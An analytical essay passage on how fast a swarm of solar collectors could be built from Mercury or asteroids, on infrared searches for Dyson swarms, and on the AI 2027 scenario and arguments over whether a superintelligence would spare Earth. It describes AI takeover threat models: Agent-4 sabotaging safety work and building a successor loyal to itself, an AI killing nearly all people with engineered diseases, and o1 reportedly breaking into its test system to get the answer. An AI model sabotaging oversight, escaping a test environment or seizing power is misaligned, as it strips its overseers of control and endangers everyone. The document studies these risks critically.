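The other assumptions matter much less. Starting with a thousandth of the panels adds six or seven years, and halving the share of power used for lifting adds about four. Armstrong and Sandberg are right that the details make little difference as long as the loop works.

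It is harder to judge whether energy from the collectors could drive the construction of more. Under the paper's assumptions, a collector takes two or three days to generate the energy needed to make and launch another, while a solar panel on Earth takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another panel. Most of that difference is reasonable, because sunlight near Mercury is about 50 times stronger than the average on the ground on Earth, and most of each collector is metal sheet.

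The calculation also covers only the collectors. Mines, refineries and launchers would have to multiply at the same pace and all fit on one small planet. When half of Mercury was left, they would have to strip nearly two centimetres of rock from its entire surface every second.

### Why the surface would overheat

Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling Mercury's core might be a problem, but they don't calculate how hot the waste heat would make the surface. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* does. If the Sun's whole output were turned into heat at Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 K. The 31-year plan needs far less power, but still too much. If the launchers released as much heat at the surface as the energy they put into lifting material, the surface would reach about 11,000 K near the end, almost twice as hot as the Sun's surface.

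One can turn the calculation round and ask how fast the work could go at a temperature the machines could survive. Separating all of Mercury's material against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, its binding energy. A surface can radiate σT⁴ watts per square metre by the Stefan–Boltzmann law, so the shortest time is

time = h × 1.8 × 10³⁰ / (7.5 × 10¹³ × σT⁴)

where 7.5 × 10¹³ is Mercury's surface area in square metres and h is the heat released on the surface for each joule of lifting. The post takes h as 1. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of one-tenth for lifting would make it 9, if all the remaining energy turned to heat on the ground.

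| Surface temperature | h = 1 | h = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 50 years | 470 years |

Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 K, so even in the 840-year case machines would be working on melting ground. Most of Mercury's materials boil by about 3,000 K, and tantalum hafnium carbide, the most heat-resistant solid the post considers, melts at around 4,000 K.

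These times are also too short, because they are based on a fixed surface area and the planet shrinks. For a planet of uniform density, allowing for the shrinkage multiplies every entry in the table by 5/3. At h = 1, the times for the three hotter cases become roughly 1,400, 280 and 90 years.

Electromagnetic launchers would help, since they could in theory be almost perfectly efficient. But to finish in 31 years while keeping the surface at 1,000 K, they could waste only about one joule for every 700 they put into lifting, even if they spread the work evenly over the whole period. With exponential growth, nearly all the work comes near the end. In the simplified calculation, with h = 1, the surface reaches 2,000 K about six years before the finish, when the machines have removed only about a thousandth of Mercury.

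Some critics made a weaker objection, that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics because mirrors cannot focus sunlight to make something hotter than the Sun's surface. That is true of mirrors, but Sandberg replied that the plan converts the light to electricity and sends it to Mercury as microwaves. Electricity has no such limit, and laboratories already use it to heat gases above that temperature. The waste heat would still be a problem.

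### Thinner collectors and smaller worlds

The best reply to the heat objection is that a swarm doesn't need half of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg chose a thickness of half a millimetre of iron because Mercury could supply that much. They expected the reflecting film to be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by stiffer struts.

Film that thin would weigh about 8 grams per square metre, so covering the whole sphere would take 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms. If half of the mined material is still unusable, the machines have to lift 0.2% of Mercury. With h = 1, a surface at 1,000 K could shed the heat from lifting this much in about 45 years, and a surface at 2,000 K in about three. Struts, engines and transmitters would increase the mass, perhaps several-fold. Even so, it is far easier to defend the claim that a nearly complete swarm could be built within decades than the claim that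 Mercury could be removed in that time.

Sandberg has moved in this direction himself, saying in a later exchange with critics that he had come to prefer very light foils that hover on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting. To hover, a perfect mirror must weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre, so a full sphere of such mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need less than 6.5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms. "Mercury is safe, I only need the biggest asteroids", he wrote. He accepted that waste heat could slow mining that was too concentrated, and saw this as another reason to mine many asteroids at once. His main worry was planning how many machines of each kind to build at each stage.

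Small bodies would take much less time to dismantle. The energy needed to pull a body apart against its own gravity grows with the fifth power of its radius, but the surface that radiates heat grows only with the square. At a given temperature, the time needed to lift everything away is therefore proportional to the cube of the radius, so an asteroid a hundredth as wide as Mercury would take a millionth as long. Refining the material would still produce the same heat per kilogram, but the machines could do that in open space, with as many radiators as they needed.

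The asteroid belt contains about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than 1% of Mercury's mass, so building the collectors from asteroids would work only if they were thin. Sunlight there is also about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, which would slow the early doublings unless power came from elsewhere.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers several ways of moving the heat instead:

- **Storing it in the planet.** This can't work for the whole job. With h = 1, the heat comes to 5.5 million joules for every kilogram of Mercury, enough to warm rock by about 11,000 degrees.
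- **Catching rock in flight.** Launchers would throw rock a few hundred metres up, and a heavy passing satellite would scoop it out of the sky. Most of the heat would then appear in the satellite, but nobody has worked out whether the satellite would survive the impacts.
- **Building larger radiators.** Rings around the planet could hold up heat exchangers with a much greater surface area than the ground. How much energy it would take to keep the rings stable is unclear.

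The post also suggests smashing the dwarf planet Ceres into Mercury to throw material into space. It expresses doubt about most of these ideas, rightly, because each one adds machinery that has to be replicated along with the rest. Covering Mercury itself with panels seems more useful. Panels on the ground would not need launching, and in the simplified calculation the collectors in orbit take about half of the 33 years to match the area of Mercury's disc.

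### A version that people would run

Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, starts from the opposite end, with present-day machines. His factory would make its simple parts from local rock and import the complicated ones from Earth. People would run it, remotely on the Moon and in person farther away. After about 50 doublings it would become a swarm of habitats with 10¹⁶ inhabitants and 3 × 10²⁴ watts of electric power, a little under 1% of the Sun's output. (The abstract gives a final mass of 10¹⁹ tonnes, but the text allows for ten times more.)

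Reaching 10¹⁹ tonnes in fifty doublings requires a starting mass of about 9,000 tonnes. At a year per doubling, which is close to Binder's estimate for a robot economy on Earth, the project would take 50 years. Shubov points out that many industrial machines can produce their own weight in products within days. He estimates 12 to 20 days for the five or so machines that a typical part passes through. Shaping metal is therefore unlikely to limit growth, though his estimate leaves out mines, smelters and power stations.

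He is much more cautious about factories that need no people, and thinks it possible that nobody will build one until after humanity has settled the solar system. Even for his simpler factory, designing the equipment that shapes and assembles parts might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. An intelligence explosion would affect this design work most directly. With millions of AI researchers, the thinking might take months, but running the experiments and building the first few thousand tonnes of equipment would take longer.

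### What would happen to sunlight on Earth

If the builders spread the collectors evenly and left no gap for the Earth, sunlight on Earth would fall in proportion to the share of the Sun the swarm covered. Losing 1% would cool the surface by roughly 0.7 °C before any feedbacks. If the swarm doubled every eight months, it would go from covering 1% of the Sun to covering all of it in less than five years.

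A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would radiate its waste heat as infrared at about 630 K. Unless the builders sent that heat elsewhere, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, so it would not necessarily freeze. Without visible sunlight, though, the sky would be dark and plants would die.

### Searching for waste heat around other stars

The same glow should make such swarms visible from far away. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for it. He first wrote of a "shell", but *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) recounts that he soon told critics he meant a swarm of separate objects. Searches since then have mostly used infrared satellites, first IRAS and later WISE.

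The largest recent search is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues reported checking about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and finding seven that gave off too much infrared light. All seven are M dwarfs, which are small, cool, red stars. The extra light would fit partial swarms at 100 to 275 K that catch 7% to 17% of their star's output.

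Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined these stars (A to G) and three similar ones (H to J). The stars looked like ordinary M dwarfs, with none of the signs of youth that would have suggested natural discs of dust. This evidence alone gave no clear explanation for the infrared light.

The explanation seems to be galaxies far behind the stars. WISE's resolution at these wavelengths is too low to separate a star from a galaxy a few arcseconds away (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) identified radio sources close to A, B and G, and M dwarfs rarely produce such radio emission. The follow-up, *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025), showed that the source near G is the bright centre of a distant galaxy, probably of a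 rare kind in which thick dust hides a black hole that is pulling in matter, and glows strongly in the infrared.

In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and saw a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A swarm that fitted the earlier data would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, so it could not appear as a separate object. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, star D supplied only about 2% of the light attributed to it in the WISE data.

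For the other stars, the best evidence comes from Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*. They used older images to check whether the infrared light really came from each star's position. Together, the results up to July 2026 are:

| Candidates | Evidence of a background object |
|---|---|
| D, E, G | Telescopes have shown the galaxy |
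| B, C | Significant |
| A | Suggestive |
| F, H, J | Marginal |
| I | No obvious sign |

Candidate I is less promising than it looks in the table. Ren and colleagues found no obvious sign of a background object for it in the older images, but they found none for D either, and the Webb telescope then showed a galaxy there. Ren and colleagues also cite an estimate that dusty galaxies of this kind are common enough to account for all seven original candidates by chance.

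Partial swarms would in any case be odd evidence for rapid conversion. At eight months per doubling, a swarm would grow from 7% coverage to 17% in only about ten months, so astronomers would be very unlikely to observe several at that stage. Several confirmed partial swarms would suggest that their builders worked slowly or stopped on purpose.

### How much an empty sky proves

If a search of N objects finds nothing, we can be 95% confident that the true share of objects with the target feature is below about 3/N. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) applies this rule to galaxies. For five million stars, the limit is 6 × 10⁻⁷. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) gives almost the same limit, 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, if all seven candidates are false alarms. This means that at most about one star in 1.5 million has a swarm that the search could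 detect. The Milky Way has some 250 billion stars, so it could still contain up to about 170,000 such swarms.

The limit also leaves out some swarms. The search began with stars detected in visible light, so it would miss a complete swarm, which would hide its star. Very cold swarms would also be hard to detect. An abandoned swarm might not last, because collisions between collectors would produce debris that caused more collisions. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* therefore proposes looking for tiny grains of this debris in lunar soil.

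Searches of whole galaxies cover fewer objects. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) uses 129 galaxies to set upper limits of 14.6% to 2.6% on the share with galaxy-wide swarms, depending on how much starlight the swarms catch. Even a perfect search of 129 galaxies could not bring the limit below 2.3%.

In June 2025 about 25 researchers met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss where else to look. According to *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), they considered artificial minds powered by the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. Matter falling into an active one can shine as brightly as tens of billions of Suns, so a civilisation seeking as much power as possible might ignore ordinary stars. Signals would take days or years to cross such a mind, compared with about ten minutes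 for a swarm around a Sun-like star, so it might behave more like a loose federation.

A mind that wanted to hide could beam its waste heat out along the jets that black holes produce, though this would make it somewhat less efficient. The workshop's main recommendation was to search existing data for unusual objects that standard processing might have discarded. Such a search is sensible and inexpensive, but a theory that allows for both conspicuous and hidden minds is very hard to refute.

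Armstrong and Sandberg were mainly interested in the Fermi question of why we see no sign of anyone else if intelligent life is at all common. They estimate that probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from more than 2.5 million galaxies, which makes their absence more puzzling. Either very few civilisations have ever reached that stage, or nearly all of them chose not to expand, or expansion is much harder than it looks.

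The idea that AI usually destroys its creators doesn't solve the puzzle by itself, because the AI could build swarms and probes too. It would help only if these AIs usually stopped, failed or had no use for more energy.

Finding no swarms around the five million stars is good evidence that converted stars are rare, but weak evidence about what a civilisation does once it can convert one, and so about our own prospects. Suppose astronomers had expected those stars to include an average of ten civilisations old enough to build swarms, each with an even chance of building one that the search could detect. The chance of finding none would then be less than 1%, and the result would be strong evidence against conversion. But if they had expected only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single such civilisation, they would almost certainly have found nothing even if every civilisation converted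 its star. Nobody knows which expectation is closer to the truth.

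## The AI 2027 scenario, from automated research to an economy without people

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story with two endings, and has become the best-known account of its kind. It gives dates for the whole path from AI that automates its own research to factories on the prairies and satellites around the Sun, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how long their project would take without saying when it might start. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

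### One vote and two endings

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI system that does any coding task in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer. By September, 300,000 copies of a later model, Agent-4, make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. Training has given Agent-4 goals that nobody intended. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, and one of them leaks a memo to the press. In October a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it.

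In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. During 2028 Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most of the US government. The US and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where the usual permits don't apply. An AI plans everything in these zones and even tells human workers through their phones where to fit each part. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange what looks like a peace treaty, under which a single new AI, Consensus-1, replaces both.

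By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and for about three months it builds around inhabited areas. In mid-2030 the AI Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases that have already spread unnoticed. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies, so Kokotajlo and colleagues remark in a footnote that arguably only a few people died.

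In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, takes over the computing power of its five nearest American competitors and builds models whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain still develops superintelligence, but it obeys a small group of executives and officials. Most people live comfortably on a basic income, and around 2030 they start to settle the solar system.

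| Step | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes the best human coder | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| AI far outdoes people at every mental task | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones | 2028 | Announced in February 2028, running by May |
| A million new robots a month | End of 2028 | Mid-2028 (projected) |
| AIs negotiate a US–China deal | 2029 | July 2028 |
| What happens to people | Nearly all die in mid-2030 | They survive, with a few in control of the AIs |
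| Industry in space | Trillions of tons in orbit around the Sun by 2035 | Launches begin around 2030 |

The "slowdown" ending postpones superintelligence by only four months, and the robots arrive sooner than in the race ending. The slowdown changes who controls the transition much more than when it happens. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't recommend this ending as a plan. One of them, Thomas Larsen, now wants development to take "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

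### From superintelligence to an economy that needs no people

In the race ending of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. By late 2029, about two years later, people have realised that they are obsolete except in a few niche trades, such as collecting old equipment for scrap.

The first year of that rests on an analogy with the Second World War, when car factories switched to making aircraft and tanks. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume a similar conversion about five times faster, because a million superintelligences would be managing it. The US builds about a million cars a month, so they reckon a tenth of its car factories could make 100,000 robots a month. In the slowdown ending, output then has to grow tenfold between February and the middle of 2028. This is at least consistent with the analogy. Denain and Rivière found that wartime production of US fighters grew by a factor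 of 2.8 a year, and at five times that growth rate a tenfold increase would take five to six months.

The "five times" is a guess. Kokotajlo and colleagues support it with a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the normal time, though they take this with "a massive grain of salt". The evidence is weak anyway, because builders assemble a data centre from equipment already made elsewhere, whereas the robots' motors, gearboxes and chips would need new factories too. Denain and Rivière, who assumed that ordinary people would run the expansion, expected at most 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. In *AI 2027* the rate is 12 million a year two years earlier, although that figure also includes vehicles and fixed machinery.

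Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the zones' robot economy would double its output in about a year if it had to make everything itself, and faster while it could still buy from the human economy. Their main argument is a rough calculation about Tesla's Shanghai factory, which they estimate weighs well under a million tons and which produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. Perhaps, then, a fully robotic economy could also reproduce its own weight within a year.

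That comparison leaves out most of the work. The factory buys steel, batteries and parts from suppliers whose plants the calculation omits, and a car is easier to make than the machines that make cars. But the result is close to Binder's much more careful estimate for a mature robot economy. Binder and *AI 2027* differ mainly over the first doubling. Binder expects it to take several years because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries, while in *AI 2027* a year of conversion under AI management is enough to correct the mix.

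By the end of 2029, there might be enough robots to run an economy without people. If production starts at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every year, factories will have built roughly 20 million more robots by early 2030. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours as a person and produces twice as much per hour, so these robots could do the work of about 120 million people, which is less than the US workforce. That might be enough for an economy that no longer had to feed or house anyone, if the robots could run mines and chip factories, not just assembly lines. So two years is very fast but not absurd, given superintelligence at the start and governments that remove obstacles.

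### From there to the land, the sea and the planets

The next step is harder to reconcile with a doubling time of a year. Even if robot production doubled every three months, there would be fewer than 100 million robots by early 2030. If each robot used a kilowatt, the solar panels to power them all would fit inside Luxembourg. If factories and data centres used a hundred times as much power as the robots, the panels would cover an area about the size of the United Kingdom, which is less than a thousandth of the ocean's area. Panels covering 1% of the ocean would supply more than six times the energy humanity now uses.

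Industry would have to double every few weeks to fill large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues think growth might eventually be that fast, and they imagine artificial algae that double twice a day and cover the sea in two months. But they also say that growth in the scenario speeds up about thirtyfold over a few years, which would shorten today's doubling time of about twenty years to seven or eight months. At that pace, the conflict over land would come some years after 2030.

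The satellite project is more modest than it sounds. The satellites' three trillion tons is nearly three times the mass of everything people have ever built, but only about a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass. Lifting that much material off Mercury between mid-2030 and 2035 would take about ten times humanity's present power use, not counting losses. An industry that doubled every eight months could plausibly supply that. Spread into film at 8 grams per square metre, the material would catch about a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's light. That is some 20,000 times what reaches the Earth, but too small a share for anyone on the ground to notice the dimming.

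The tighter constraint is startup time. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed five years just to turn mined rock into working collectors, which is longer than this whole phase of the scenario. The satellites could be in place by 2035 only if the builders made that delay much shorter.

However, an AI wouldn't need any of this growth to kill people. In the story, Consensus-1 controls the armies and governments before it controls much land, and it waits because it cares more about being certain of success than about acting early. A less patient AI could act as soon as its machines could maintain themselves.

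### How confident the forecasters were

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that "much of this is guesswork". They consider their forecasts through 2026 much better grounded than the rest because those mostly extend existing trends. Their account of 2027, when AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything, is roughly their median guess, and they say that progress could plausibly be five times faster or slower.

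AI 2027 compares forecasting beyond that point to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It compares its estimates for the robot economy to the inventors of the steam engine guessing how fast a modern car factory could produce its own weight in cars. It attaches no probability to its dates for people's deaths (2030) or the satellites (2035).

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares said they were sure of their own story's ending but not of the route to it. Kokotajlo and colleagues are less sure of the ending, and wrote two. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland said that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that a specific scenario can be worth working through even if it is unlikely.

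The year in the title was also less firm than many readers assumed. According to Lifland, the dates roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began. By publication, co-author Scott Alexander had subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

### How the predictions have fared

In February 2026 the team marked its own predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable ones at about 65% of the predicted pace, and finds most of the descriptive ones on schedule. The details are mixed:

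- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% in mid-2025. The prediction was 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story.
- AI sped up AI research by much less than predicted, mainly because the team had overestimated how much it was already helping at the start.

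The 65% is a rough figure. It averages over categories, whereas a plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%. One of the most important measures, the length of coding task that AI can complete, scores 66% when compared with the graph the team originally published, which contained an error, and 104% when compared with what the team's model should have shown.

The race between companies was also closer than predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its American competitors by three to nine months, but the team estimated that the real gap in early 2026 was two months or less. The later chapters depend on one American and one Chinese system each getting so far ahead that nobody else can check it.

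At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team adjusts this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future. If the physical part then took as long as it does in the scenario, people would become unnecessary around the middle of 2032 and the satellites would be in place by about 2037.

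The forecasts have since moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. They define automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the team said that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction since the grading.

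The predictions graded so far concern the digital part of the scenario, such as benchmarks, money, computing power and the behaviour of software. The scenario's first special economic zone doesn't open until 2028. If all the graded predictions proved correct, the date for superintelligence would be more credible, but this would not be evidence that the number of robots can double every year or that anyone can convert a car factory in months.

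### Objections to the physical part

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the story's last steps. He argues that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are today, when those defences would improve too. If one AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, then slightly weaker AIs working for people should be able to put air filters, germ-killing lamps and virus detectors into buildings by then, which would make it much harder to spread a disease that kills almost everybody.

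In the scenario, humans have no slightly weaker AI on their side by 2030, because the American and Chinese systems have merged and the same system advises every government that might order the filters. This answers Buterin's objection only if the merger happens, and that looks like one of the less likely steps when several companies are two months apart and many people are already suspicious of AI. His objection is therefore good evidence against this ending, but weaker evidence against one in which a single system gets far ahead early.

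Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the whole timescale. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, compares AI to electricity. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and people and organisations adopting those products. Even if invention is very fast, adoption is only as fast as changes in organisations, laws and habits. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill, as in hospitals or on roads, because each new use must be tested in real conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

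*AI 2027* answers the example of the motors by having its AIs design new factories from scratch instead of waiting for old firms to reorganise. The AIs work in zones without the usual rules, for governments that are afraid of losing a war. Countries have occasionally industrialised at something like this speed when they felt threatened, though never with doubling times of a year. But designers find out what is wrong with a new factory by running it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about learning from real use applies to a superintelligent engineer too, unless its simulations are so good that it seldom needs to test anything.

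The two sides disagree less about the consequences of superintelligence than about whether it is coming soon. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, they agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much more capable systems existed, and that a system able to do everything people do would not be a normal technology. The robot zones never open if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the next ten years. If they are wrong, the forty years that factories took to adopt electric motors is little guide to how long the zones would take to fill, and Binder's arithmetic on machine tools and building times is a better one.

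## Whether such an intelligence would spare the Earth

Machines able to convert whole planets would still need a reason to convert one where people live. They could leave a gap in a swarm of solar collectors so that sunlight still reached the Earth, and build their factories where nobody lives. Whether they would do so depends on their goals and on how much they would lose by holding back.

### Why almost any goal calls for matter and energy

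In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would develop four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Resources are useful for almost any goal because an AI can turn them into more hardware, backups and protection, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*.

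The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme case "infrastructure profusion" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The encyclopedia entry *Malignant AI failure mode* defines it as turning large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for a goal that hinders humanity's long-term potential.

People usually quote Yudkowsky's version, in which the AI doesn't hate you or love you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this is a weak motive, because everyone alive weighs about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms in total, or one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's mass. An AI would gain far more from the land and sunlight that people depend on than from their bodies.

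*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent chooses the plan whose final states have the highest total value across all regions. The agent is indifferent to a region if every final state of that region contributes the same value. If it can get more resources out of such a region than it puts in, and the surplus would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan interferes with the region.

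The result also covers an agent that cares a little. It will still strip the region if

gain elsewhere > Δu

where Δu is the difference, by the agent's own standards, between the best and the worst that could happen in the region.

Richer resources elsewhere don't protect the Earth, because the agent can take both. To show that it would leave people alone, one must show that it would lose more than it gained by stripping the Earth. The agent may also alter a region it cares about. In a toy universe made of bits, an agent that likes ones burns nearly every bit in regions it doesn't care about, and even in those it cares about, it sets bits to one and burns the rest.

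These theorems concern a perfect maximiser, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems, which have to rely on approximations, may not find or follow such plans. The theorems also don't establish when the agent would use the Earth's resources.

### Goals that run out

An AI might have a goal it can complete. If its only goal is to make a million paperclips and one good factory gives it a 99.9999% chance of success, using all the matter in the solar system could raise that chance by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Any rule or competing goal that outweighed this gain would keep the AI from using that matter.

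Economists use Herbert Simon's word "satisficing" for accepting any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that a satisficer could build a powerful maximiser to do the job, because that plan is also good enough. In a 2024 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to a lazy person who creates hard-working genies. A satisficer might therefore convert the world. How likely it is to do so depends on how it chooses between adequate plans, which the objection does not specify.

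Diminishing returns also weaken an AI's reason to take the Earth's sunlight. If an AI values every doubling of its energy equally, adding the sunlight that reaches the Earth to the rest of the Sun's output is worth less than a billionth of a doubling. The gain is still positive, so an AI that placed no value on the Earth would take that sunlight.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that an AI needs some patience before seizing power is worth the trouble, and that how much it needs depends on how quickly it can take over and use what it gains. An AI that halved the value of everything for each year of waiting would value a swarm finished in 33 years at about a ten-billionth of one finished today, so it would have little interest in Mercury. However, it would also lose 6% of the value of any project by delaying it for a month to protect people, so if it did want the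 Earth's surface, it would be in a hurry. Caring only about one place would restrain an AI even less, because an AI that cared only about one city could use the rest of the planet to defend it.

Yudkowsky thinks the market will select against AIs with modest goals, because a company whose AI went off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel would call it a failure and build another. As evidence that training produces persistence, he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a way into the system running the test, started the program itself and had it print the answer.

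That is persistence at a task, which is different from an unlimited appetite. A commenter on the essay offered the counterexample of HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its developers rewarded it only for winning, and once a win is secure it often takes a needlessly slow route. So a system can try very hard until it reaches its goal and then stop. The selection argument is harder to answer, because a single exception among many AIs with limited goals would be enough to convert the Earth unless the others restrained it.

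### Half a billionth of the sunlight

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room. The Earth catches only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky replies that being able to spare something doesn't imply being willing to give it up. When the French billionaire Bernard Arnault had $170 billion, the same fraction of his wealth was $77, but that didn't mean he would send you $77.

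He adds that an AI that cared about people would need only a small part of the solar system's resources to support them. Human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

The comparison with Arnault defeats the argument it addresses, but readers pointed out that he has given about $100 million to charity, or 0.06% of his fortune. An AI that gave away the same share of the Sun's light could support 1.3 million causes that each needed as much as the Earth receives. Humanity would then only have to be among the 1.3 million things the AI cared about most, and it might well be, since humans created the AI and wrote most of what it was trained on.

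AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the most influential case that an AI might spare people in a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on many things, including respect for gods they don't believe in. Training probably produces messy preferences, so he thinks some of them could plausibly favour keeping people alive.

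Yudkowsky also starts from messy preferences but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that if an AI has a hundred separate wants, at least one will probably be insatiable. If each want has an independent 3% chance of being insatiable, there is a 95% chance that at least one is. But if each has an independent 3% chance of including some concern for people, the chance that at least one does is also 95%, so an AI could easily have both an insatiable want and some concern for people.

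Whether the AI then spares the Earth depends on how it combines its concerns. If each concern gets a share of the AI's resources, a billionth for humanity is enough. If the AI instead maximises total value, the same billionth has to do more good by its standards when spent on humanity than on anything else. With a billion galaxies in reach, that share is a whole galaxy, so the AI would have to prefer a living Earth to a galaxy full of whatever it likes best. People usually treat strangers in something like the first way, since few would kill their neighbours for a slightly larger estate. Nobody knows which way a superintelligence would combine its concerns.

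Soares doubts that slight concern would help much. He thinks getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. An AI that cared about something resembling people might also prefer an improved imitation. The toy universe illustrates the same problem, which is serious for Christiano's argument because "some concern for people" covers many things that people would hate.

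In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AIs took all power against their developers' wishes. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about an 85% chance that this motive would be enough for people to survive the industrial expansion that follows. Adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead, he expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction.

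The first number, the 85% chance of at least slight concern, matters most. One reader put it at no more than 10–15%, in which case the expansion would kill most people about nine times in ten. Yudkowsky and Soares call the death of everyone overwhelmingly more likely than survival in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book.

*John Clark Levin's Shortform* disputes a different part of the estimate. Levin thinks people would fight back as factories spread instead of dying quietly, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

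"Sparing" can also be more or less generous. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and storing them as uploads might take a trillionth. An AI with only a slight preference for human survival might choose whichever option satisfied it with the fewest resources.

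### Trade, and the fear of being watched

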